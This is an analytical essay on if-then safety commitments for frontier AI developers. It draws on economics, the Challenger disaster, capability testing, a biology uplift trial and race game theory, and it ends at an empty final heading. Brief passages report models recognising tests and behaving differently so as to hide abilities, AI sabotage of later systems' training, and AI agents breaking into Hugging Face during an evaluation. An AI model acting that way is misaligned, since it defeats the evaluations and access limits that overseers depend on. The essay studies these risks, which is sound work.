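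This reply does not apply to every model or every threat. Guarding a developer's own copies of a model's weights has no value once the developer has published them. Securing the weights also does not stop customers from misusing a model through the ordinary service, so the developer still needs filters and monitoring suited to particular dangers. It also does little to protect the ideas behind a model. In a later report, RAND found that technical insights are far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A rival that learned those insights could train a similar model without stealing anything else.

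The reply is also weaker for the most disruptive measures. Under the SL5 draft, companies would have to move large amounts of data between secure sites on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. A company that adopted this rule years too early would lose much speed for little benefit. The task force's plan reduces this problem by letting companies postpone the most disruptive measures, but they would still have to pay for the buildings and hardware in advance, even if they never needed SL5.

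## Deciding in advance and deciding under pressure

A developer could do all this early work and still leave each release decision until the model is ready. The third premise is that it would often make a worse decision at that point, with a finished product and customers waiting. Economists have described two ways this can happen: present bias, a kind of impatience, and time inconsistency, which affects even perfectly patient decision-makers.

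### Present bias

People with present bias give extra weight to whatever happens now. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1997) describes this as a preference for an earlier moment over a later one that grows as the earlier moment gets closer. Someone may sincerely plan to start saving next month and then put it off again when next month comes.

Suppose a developer will finish a model next year. Delaying the release would cost 8 in revenue at that point but avoid a loss of 10 later (the numbers are invented). The developer counts anything in the future at 0.7 of its value. A year before the release date, it counts the cost of delay as 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 and the avoided loss as 0.7 × 10 = 7, so it plans to delay. On the release date, it counts the lost revenue in full, at 8, but the later loss still at 7, so it releases the model even though it has learned nothing new about the danger.

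An immediate penalty of more than 1 for breaking the plan would restore it, because releasing would then be worth less than 7. If the penalty is a fine at the end of a long court case, the developer discounts it too, so it must exceed 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4.

Lecture slides from Duke University (2024) distinguish "naive" people, who wrongly expect to stick to their plans, from "sophisticated" people, who know they will give in. A naive developer sees no need for a penalty to hold it to its plans. But knowing that you will give in is not enough to prevent it. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that when a reward is immediate, sophisticated people may take it even sooner than naive ones, since someone who expects to give in next month has little reason to hold out this month.

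*Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) treats departures from steady discounting as well established and leaves open which model best explains them. Combining people's preferences can create a bias that none of them has, as *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) shows, so a company's managers will not necessarily correct each other's impatience. Suppose two executives have equal influence, and one values every year equally while the other halves the value of each further year. On average they give a weight of 1 to the present, 0.75 to next year and 0.625 to the year after. If releasing a model would bring revenue of 8 next year and a loss of 10 a year later, they plan to delay, because the weighted loss of 6.25 is more than the weighted revenue of 6. A year later the weighted revenue is 8 and the weighted loss is 7.5, so they release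 the model, although neither executive's preferences have changed.

In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, three-quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), a later paper by the same economists, proves that when people's time preferences differ, every efficient way of combining them is inconsistent over time unless one person dictates the choice. Other economists have replied that a group can stay consistent if it keeps using the weights from its original plan instead of resetting them each year, which is roughly what a rule made in advance does. These results don't measure how biased an AI company is, and laboratory choices differ greatly from a board's decision about a product.

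Deciding early also helps only if the developer would initially choose to delay. A developer that would bear only a fifth of the loss counts the future loss as 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and plans from the start to release. Deciding early can't replace liability or regulation in that case.

### Time inconsistency without impatience

Kydland and Prescott describe a problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that would remain even if nobody were impatient. Suppose a government does not want houses on a flood plain but would build dams to protect any houses that were there. People would not live there if they believed the government would never build the dams. But they know it will protect them once they have built, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Each decision is the best one available at the time, yet the result is worse than if the government had banned building at the start.

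In their two-period model, people make a decision x₁ that depends on the policy π₂ they expect a policymaker to choose later. When the time comes, the policymaker treats x₁ as fixed. The best plan made in advance also counts the effect of π₂ on x₁, multiplied by the value of changing x₁. The two choices generally differ unless expectations of the policy do not affect what people do or the change in their behaviour does not matter.

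Kydland and Prescott write that myopia does not cause the problem, and that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" to have it. In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) points out that it can arise even in a society of identical households. The Nobel Prize (2004) background paper on Kydland and Prescott's work describes it as a problem for many policy decisions, including those on taxes and interest rates.

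An AI regulator could face the flood-plain problem. It might announce that it will block any model without strong safeguards, hoping that developers will build them. But if a developer finishes an unprotected model that hospitals and businesses want, the regulator's best remaining choice may be to approve it with a few conditions. Developers who foresee this will spend less on safeguards. Developers' own promises can create the same problem for lawmakers. A legislature might drop a bill because companies have promised to restrain themselves, and a company could then gain by breaking its promise.

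A company can counter its own present bias with a private arrangement, such as tying executives' pay to the original plan, but overcoming time inconsistency requires a commitment that other people can see and believe, because the aim is to change what they do.

### Tying one's own hands

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up options. A negotiator who visibly cannot accept less than a certain price may get that price, while one who is free to compromise will face pressure to do so. The philosopher Jon Elster was more interested in people who bind their future selves. His *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its title from the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them.

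Elster thought that binding yourself means setting something in motion in the outside world, not just resolving to be firm. Ulysses' plan worked because the ropes held and his crew, with wax in their ears, could not hear him ask for release. By this standard, a safety framework that a company can rewrite on its own is closer to a resolution than to a binding commitment.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more doubtful about applying the idea of self-binding to politics, where people who appear to bind themselves are often trying to bind others. A leading AI developer that calls for strict rules may be trying to bind both itself and others. This weakens the analogy with someone who gives up only their own freedom, though it does not make the rules wrong.

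### Small exceptions before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed, letting hot gas escape from a rocket booster. A presidential commission blamed flawed decisions at NASA, and its report gave the impression that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose the case as an example of misconduct, but after more than a year of research she found that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. She concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct" (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*).

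Engineers had not predicted any damage to the O-rings in the original design. When damage appeared, they first treated it as a possible danger, then analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. After a successful flight, that judgement became a precedent for accepting similar damage, and later for accepting more. In 1985, after an especially bad case, managers imposed a "launch constraint", which required an extra review before each flight. The manager of the booster project then formally waived it before every flight up to Challenger, without fixing the seals.

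The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). It was 36°F (2°C) at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) noted that NASA would normally have required proof that the flight was safe, but that night the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. They had no test data on O-rings in the cold. They had recognised the need a year earlier, but the work had low priority because NASA had already classed the O-ring damage as acceptable. Thiokol's managers eventually voted, without the engineers, to withdraw the objection.

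The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same pattern behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, when a piece of insulating foam damaged a wing. NASA had come to treat each earlier foam strike that did no serious harm as evidence that the next would be safe. The board's report is not fully independent support for Vaughan's account, because Vaughan wrote one of its chapters. The board also found that NASA had sometimes stopped flying for months over faults clearly linked to losing a shuttle. So the agency still responded to some dangers under pressure, but it coped worst with ambiguous warnings that gradually became more serious.

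The Challenger disaster supports deciding in advance how much damage or cold should stop a launch. It also shows that such a rule can fail. A launch constraint was already in place, but the project managers who wanted to fly could waive it, and each waiver made the next seem more ordinary.

### Explaining away warnings about AI

Some people who favour pausing AI development think developers have treated warning signs in much the same way. They argue that someone writing an if-then commitment in 2020 might well have promised to pause if a model acted deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since shown behaviour that at least resembles this, and development has continued. These critics want developers to honour the promises they would have made, which the critics call retroactive if-then commitments. They don't think a model has to clearly meet the old condition,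 because they believe developers should be cautious when a system looks potentially dangerous.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because anyone who writes the 2020 promise today knows which milestones models have since passed and can choose those. People may also have good reasons for changing their minds. In 2020 they might have assumed that a deceptive model would be capable enough to do great damage, then found that the first examples were clumsy. Without a written record, it is hard to tell whether a developer has learned something or found an excuse. A real commitment would provide that record, especially if it specified what evidence would justify relaxing it.

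### Agreeing on a condition instead of a date

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive may still agree on what to do if it does, as Karnofsky hoped. Suppose delaying the next model causes a loss of 8 but avoids a loss of 10 if the model is dangerous, ignoring discounting. Someone who thinks the chance of danger is 90 per cent would delay now, and someone who thinks it is 10 per cent would not, but both would delay if they knew the model was dangerous.

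Delaying now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 1 by the worried person's estimate and 0.1 × 10 − 8 = −7 by the doubter's, so they cannot agree. Delaying only when a reliable test finds the danger is worth 0.9 × (10 − 8) = 1.8 to the worried person and 0.1 × (10 − 8) = 0.2 to the doubter. Both should accept this policy as long as running the test reduces its value by less than 0.2, and the worried person prefers it to delaying now.

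Agreeing before the capability exists may also be easier because no company can yet be sure that it will be the one that has to stop. Once a model reaches the threshold, its developer knows exactly what it would lose by following the rule. A company with a large lead can probably guess in advance, though, so this uncertainty helps most when several companies are at a similar stage of development.

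This compromise covers disagreements about timing but not about harm. If the doubter thinks the capability would cause a loss of only 5, they won't think delaying is worth 8, even after the test finds the capability. The two people may also agree on a condition in general terms and then argue about whether a model has met it.

### The case for discretion

A developer that makes a rule years ahead does so when it knows least about the capability, the available safeguards and the benefits it would give up. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, this kind of reasoning seemed to settle the question among economists until 1977. They thought a central bank could choose a good policy when the time came, so a rule appeared to add nothing. Present bias and time inconsistency may prevent that choice, but they do not make knowledge gained later any less valuable.

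Kydland and Prescott advised using economic theory to compare rules before adopting one. AI developers have little tested theory for such comparisons. But Kydland and Prescott also thought that poor understanding was a reason to avoid constant adjustment and rely on simple, steady policies.

Suppose the loss in the original example will be either 10 or 2, and the developer finds out which just before release. With no rule, it releases the model in both cases, because its present bias makes it count even a loss of 10 as only 7, which is less than the 8 it gains from releasing. A rigid rule makes it delay in both cases. A third option is to let it release the model if it pays a penalty of 2.4, which lowers the value of releasing to 5.6. It then delays when the loss would be 10, which it counts as 7, and releases when the loss would be 2, which it counts as 1.4. The table gives the average gain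 from each policy compared with delaying, without discounting. It leaves out the penalty, which someone else receives.

| Policy | 90% chance of the large loss | 50% chance of the large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | 0 | 0 |
| No rule | −1.2 | 2 |
| Penalty of 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |

The rigid rule is better than no rule only when the chance of the large loss is above 75 per cent. The penalty does better than either because it cancels the extra weight the developer puts on immediate revenue, which is 30 per cent of 8. The developer then releases the model exactly when the loss would be below 8, as an unbiased developer would. In practice nobody knows the right percentage, and the penalty works only if the developer counts the whole loss as its own.

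### Exceptions and the power to revise

Economists who study rules with exceptions have reached similar conclusions. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) argues that a government should be able to overrule its central bank, but with a penalty large enough that it does so only in extreme circumstances. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies people who are tempted to overspend but may also have genuine needs. It finds that, under certain conditions, the best rule sets a minimum amount of saving and leaves people free to save more. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum set of safeguards that nobody could waive, with discretion over any further safeguards.

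Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and hard to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that new rules from Congress take effect only after two years. A similar delay would help a developer with present bias. The developer could still correct a bad rule for later models, but could not change the rule to release the model it had just finished. Someone with no stake in the release should also decide what counts as an emergency, or the exception may become as routine as NASA's waivers.

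A penalty gives staff a reason to conclude that a model has not reached the threshold. In the example, a developer that reports the danger must delay or pay 2.4, while one that overlooks it can release the model without paying. Someone with no stake in the result should therefore run the decisive test.

If a developer can revise a promise on its own, without consequences, and for the model it is about to release, it faces no penalty for breaking the promise and will act as it would have without it. Revisions triggered by a rival's behaviour raise separate questions about competition, as does the dispute over Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

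A developer that can publicly revise its promise still has some reason to keep it, since staff may object and critics will notice. In the original example, the embarrassment would be enough to keep the developer to its plan if it amounted to a penalty of slightly more than 1. But the penalty has to grow with the stakes. If the revenue were 80 and the later loss 100, it would have to be more than 10, so criticism that is enough to make a developer keep a small promise may be too weak when the stakes are larger.

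## Whether a dangerous capability can be defined and detected in time

Even a developer that intends to keep an if-then commitment has to notice when its condition has been met. The fourth premise is that developers can specify in advance which capability would be dangerous, and can detect it in a model before the model does any harm.

### From a feared outcome to a threshold

No test can directly measure whether a model will lead to a catastrophe, so developers have to work backwards from the outcome they fear to an ability they can test for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes one way to do this. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold, the highest level of risk it will accept. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing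 safely. Researchers then build a risk model, which maps the steps between an AI system and the harm, and use it to find the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government will accept an extra 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a catastrophic attack because of a new model. If one group attempts such an attack every 20 years, the government can accept a model that raises a group's chance of success by at most 2 percentage points, since 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. If attempts come every two years, the limit falls to 0.2 percentage points. The right threshold depends heavily on how often people try, which nobody knows well.

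Koessler and her co-authors consider such risk estimates highly unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. The computing power used in training is much easier to measure, and developers can forecast it early. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and her co-authors would use it only to identify models that deserve closer attention.

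Even a carefully worded capability threshold can be hard to apply. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes how the company changed its thresholds for models that speed up AI research. One of the old thresholds was a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The new one is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. Applying the old threshold means deciding which tasks make up a junior researcher's job, while applying the new one means estimating how much a model contributes to progress. The clearest evidence for that estimate would be a year of very fast progress that had already happened.

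### From the threshold to a practical test

Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment begins its weapons example with an ideal experiment in which determined people without expertise would try to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can run this experiment, since it would involve real weapons, so he lists easier substitutes. Participants could attempt the hardest steps in a laboratory using a harmless organism. A human expert could also stand in for a future model and advise participants by chat. This would show where advice helps most, and researchers could turn the transcripts into questions for an automated test. The easiest substitute is a set of exam-style questions about chemistry or biology, and most testing in 2024 was of this kind.

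Developers deliberately make the quick tests easier than the real task. A model that cannot answer exam questions probably cannot guide a novice through months of laboratory work, so a low score is good evidence of safety. But a model that answers them correctly may still be unable to help a beginner who does not know what to ask, so a high score is much weaker evidence of danger.

Because the tests are only approximate, a developer can leave a safety margin, as Anthropic did in its first policy, and act when results suggest that the threshold is near. The margin has to cover both the progress a model makes between tests and the abilities it may gain later from better prompts, extra training or new tools. With a wider margin, developers catch more of the dangerous models in time but also build more safeguards that they do not yet need.

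### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

This method works well as long as models fail the easy tests. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. The results no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low, but they were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" and said that thresholds set in advance had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected.

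In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic experiment, the largest public trial of its kind, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

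Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). This result is weak reassurance, because the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

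Other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

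The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within two months. It is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. On the other hand, they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, which an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

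The models in the trial were also no longer the newest when the results appeared. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, and participants could use them only in the final weeks.

Hong and colleagues found that tracking each step revealed effects that the final success rate did not show. If future trials used the same tasks and measurements, researchers could compare successive models and see whether their help was growing, even if few novices finished.

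### Why test results can mislead

Tests can miss an ability that a model has, because a model that fails with one set of prompts may succeed with another, after further training, or with better tools. Karnofsky recommends giving skilled researchers the time and resources to get the best possible performance from the model, but they can't try every method that outsiders will invent after release. Tests can also overstate an ability, because a model may have memorised similar problems from its training data and would do worse on new ones.

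Tests also stop being informative when models become too good at them. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A threshold of 40 hours, for example, would be clearly defined, but METR could not confidently tell whether a model had reached it until someone wrote longer tasks and measured how long people take to do them.

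Dangerous capabilities are also harder to detect because models can recognise when they are being tested, as OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported in September 2025. A model that behaves differently during a test could hide an ability or appear safer than it is. This affects tests of a model's tendencies more than tests of its knowledge. A correct answer to a hard question shows knowledge even if the model recognised the test, but a low score is reassuring only if the model tried to do well.

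### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

When test results are unclear, a developer can wait for proof that the model is dangerous, or it can apply safeguards because it can't rule the danger out. Waiting is hard to defend when the model will be out of date before the proof is gathered. Anthropic has applied safeguards without waiting for proof, and so did OpenAI in August 2026, when it had only preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" its Critical threshold.

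Taken literally, the second rule would cover every model, because nobody can completely rule out a dangerous ability. So the developer has to say how much doubt triggers safeguards, or "cannot rule out" will be as open to interpretation as the threshold it was supposed to clarify. For example, the developer might require safeguards unless a model fails a specified set of tests after a specified effort to make it succeed.

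A developer that acts before a danger is confirmed will sometimes respond to false alarms, paying for safeguards on harmless models and perhaps blocking legitimate researchers with its filters. Uncertainty also makes it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that when it reached a threshold, its evidence would help convince other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty gave it "a weak external case" for action across the industry. A rival asked to adopt the same safeguards can correctly reply that nobody has shown the danger to be real.

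### How accurate a test has to be

The invented example of three policies shows how much these errors matter. In that example, reacting after the harm had an expected cost of 20, applying safeguards to every model cost 7, and testing first cost 3.1. The last figure assumed a perfect test. If the test misses a fraction m of dangerous models, the developer bears the full loss of 1,000 for those models and a cost of 105 for the ones it catches. The expected cost of testing first becomes

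1 + 0.02 × [(1 − m) × 105 + m × 1,000] = 1 + 0.02 × (105 + 895m).

Testing first costs more than always applying safeguards once m passes about 22 per cent, but it costs less than reacting to harm until m reaches about 94 per cent. Even a poor test is therefore much better than none if the alternative is to wait for the harm. A developer that could afford to protect every model needs a fairly good test to justify doing less.

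False alarms also add to the cost. If the test flags a fraction f of harmless models, the developer spends an extra 0.98 × 5 × f = 4.9f on safeguards for them. The table compares a strict test, which flags a model only on clear evidence of danger, with a cautious one, which flags a model unless danger can be ruled out. It also shows the results if safeguards cost 50 instead of 5, as they might if they required a long delay.

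| Policy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cost if safeguards cost 5 | Cost if safeguards cost 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test | 20% | 0% | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Cautious test | 5% | 30% | 5.5 | 19.6 |
| Always apply safeguards | – | – | 7 | 52 |
| React after the harm | – | – | 20 | 20 |

When safeguards impose little burden, the cautious test is better because a missed danger does far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. When they impose a heavy burden, the cautious test is barely better than reacting after harm, and the strict test is clearly the best policy. This suggests that developers should use different triggers for different responses. Weak evidence may justify filters and closer monitoring, while a long pause needs stronger evidence.

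The same numbers help explain why precautionary triggers persuade so few people. Out of 1,000 models, 20 would be dangerous, and the cautious test would flag 19 of them along with 294 of the 980 harmless ones. About 6 per cent of the flagged models would be dangerous, so a sceptic who dismissed any given alarm would usually be right. But if safeguards cost 5, ignoring every alarm would cost much more than acting on them all.

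These are illustrations, and nobody knows the miss rate of a real test for catastrophic abilities. To measure it directly, researchers would need a set of models they already knew were dangerous.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold reached

The miss rate also depends on who interprets the results. A developer that would have to add expensive safeguards or pause if it found a danger has the same reason to overlook it as one that would be fined. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic justified rewriting its policy in 2026 partly on the grounds that the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that the higher thresholds had been reached.

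The invented example shows why costly safeguards make the problem worse. Safeguards prevent a loss of 900 if a model is dangerous. If they cost 5, society should want them whenever the chance of danger is above 5 ÷ 900, or about 0.6 per cent. A developer that would bear only a tenth of the loss gains from them only if the chance is above 5 ÷ 90, or about 6 per cent. If the safeguards cost 50, society should want them at about 6 per cent, but the developer would hold out until the chance reached about 56 per cent. It could do so without lying, because ambiguous results can be honestly read in the way that suits it.

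Cheaper safeguards reduce this incentive, but some dangers may need expensive ones. Stating the threshold as a level of risk does not remove the incentive either, since Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could then produce artificially low risk estimates. An outside judge is a more direct solution. Karnofsky thinks the long-run success of if-then commitments probably depends on whether enough qualified auditors emerge.

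Anthropic's 2026 policy goes only a small way towards this. It requires the company to publish Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain its decisions to proceed. Outsiders have to review a report only if the model is "highly capable", a very demanding standard, and Anthropic has also significantly redacted the published version. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but say that without outside review Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them by committing to work with them.

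Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a separate task from judging whether a model exceeds that level. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the level, because it involves weighing possible deaths against benefits that other people would lose. Testing a model requires technical skill and full access to it, which a government institute or an independent auditor could have. Outside judges can also be biased. An auditor paid by the developer may want to keep its client, and an official who expects blame for a disaster but not for a delay may see danger too readily. But these pressures would differ from the developer's own, and a convenient interpretation of the results would be less likely to satisfy two judges with opposite incentives than to satisfy one.

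### Dangers that nobody listed

Developers can only test for dangers they have thought of. Karnofsky accepts that the greatest risks may be ones that receive little attention today or that nobody has imagined. Companies also disagree about known dangers. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite added a category for AI systems that sabotage the training or use of later systems, and removed references to cyber operations without explaining why. Seven months later, OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyber capability.

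One response is to limit general ability, which would not require anyone to name the danger. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using perplexity to set the limit. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and OpenAI adopted the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its logarithm, log-perplexity, is the average of −log of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower value means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

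Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be and says that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would agree not to pass a certain level until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. This would make them stop and look for new dangers at a point fixed in advance.

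Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a threshold, and Pachocki lists several, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers measure it on different texts, and the result does not correspond to any particular task. Letting a model reason before it answers greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity, so a perplexity limit would not capture that progress, much as limits on training compute do not. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a word equally well, with a total log loss of 1.4, the one that treats the word as a single token scores 1.4 per token, and the one that splits it in two averages 0.7. Developers could avoid this problem by measuring loss per character.

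OpenAI sensibly proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Developers can use a general measure like this to decide when to search more widely for dangers, but not to predict what they will find or to choose which safeguard to build.

### Dangers that arise before release

Many commitments require the decisive test before a company releases a model. That is early enough to guard against misuse by customers, who cannot use the model before its release. But a thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and a model that can act on its own may do damage during training or while staff use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any public release.

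OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders can use it. During research, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, it relies more on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and says AI may be harder to assess as rigorously, because models become complex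 in new ways at each level of ability.

A model keeps changing during training, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Frequent tests keep results more current, but they slow the work and leave less time for thorough experiments. At the start of a training run there may be no version worth testing, so the developer has to choose its first safeguards based on forecasts and what earlier models could do.

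## Competitive pressure and the promise to stop

A developer that detects a dangerous capability in time still has to stop, and it has more to lose by stopping if a rival carries on. The fifth premise is that developers will keep their promises anyway. Economic models give little reason to expect a company acting alone to do so, and Anthropic's promise to pause, the best known of its kind, lasted less than two and a half years.

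### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each close to building a dangerous model. Each can hold back until its safeguards are ready, or proceed. The table shows invented values for each outcome, first for A and then for B.

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A proceeds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, would each rather both hold back than both proceed. A still gains by proceeding whatever B does, because its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B proceeds. B faces the same choice, so both proceed and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can lead developers to proceed even when they fully understand the danger.

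A penalty of more than 1 for proceeding reverses the result. With a penalty of 1.5, proceeding is worth 2.5 to A if B holds back and −0.5 if B proceeds, so A does better by holding back either way. But the penalty has to apply to both developers. If A binds itself to the penalty and B does not, A holds back, B proceeds, and A gets 0, which is less than the 1 it would have had without the commitment.

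A third policy is to hold back only if the rival verifiably does the same. The next table shows what A gets from each policy.

| A's policy | B always holds back | B always proceeds | B holds back if A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Always proceed | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold back if B does | 3 | 1 | 3 |

B has no reason to hold back unconditionally, because doing so is never better than the conditional policy and is worse if A proceeds. That leaves B with proceeding or the conditional policy. Against either, the conditional policy is never worse for A than proceeding, and if B also chooses the conditional policy, A gets 3 instead of 1.

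This works only if the promise can be verified, because B could promise to hold back and secretly carry on. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for the other developer to respond, the expected payoff from cheating is 4(1 − d) + d = 4 − 3d. When d is above one third, that is less than the 3 B gets by keeping the promise. Inspections wouldn't have to be very good to make this agreement work, but they would have to be better if the gain from cheating were larger.

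The game changes if breaking away is worth less, for example because a developer that proceeds alone might cause an accident that drives away its customers. If breaking away is worth only 2, a developer does best to hold back when its rival holds back, and still does best to proceed when its rival proceeds. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p and proceeding is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so A should hold back if p is above one half. Both developers can then hold back without the threat of a penalty, as long as each has enough evidence that the other intends to.

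Some rivals may not want a joint pause. If B doubts the danger and values a joint pause at less than 1, it will proceed whatever A offers. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks some companies close to the frontier are like this, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He expects them to treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. A conditional offer to such a company does no harm, but only persuasion or a penalty would change its behavior.

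### Formal models of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which slows it by the same amount. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

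When two teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s, the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. The other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s minus the lead, for an expected payoff of about that amount. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between the teams. It therefore stays behind only if s is no more than the lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5.

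Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that additional teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can information about capabilities, since teams that know they are closely matched have a reason to cut safety. This finding is not evidence against verifying that a rival is holding back, because the teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are but cannot make an agreement and check that the others are keeping it.

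The Anh Han and three co-authors added agreements of this kind in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022). In their model, safe developers advance slowly, unsafe ones advance quickly but may lose their gains in an accident, and developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. Punishing all unsafe development can backfire when the risk is low enough for society to benefit from the extra speed. They instead let developers choose whether to sign a binding pledge, and punished only signatories that broke it. In a short race, this led to good outcomes for society in all the scenarios they considered. The result depends on the punishment, so it doesn't support pledges that a company can drop without penalty.

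### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

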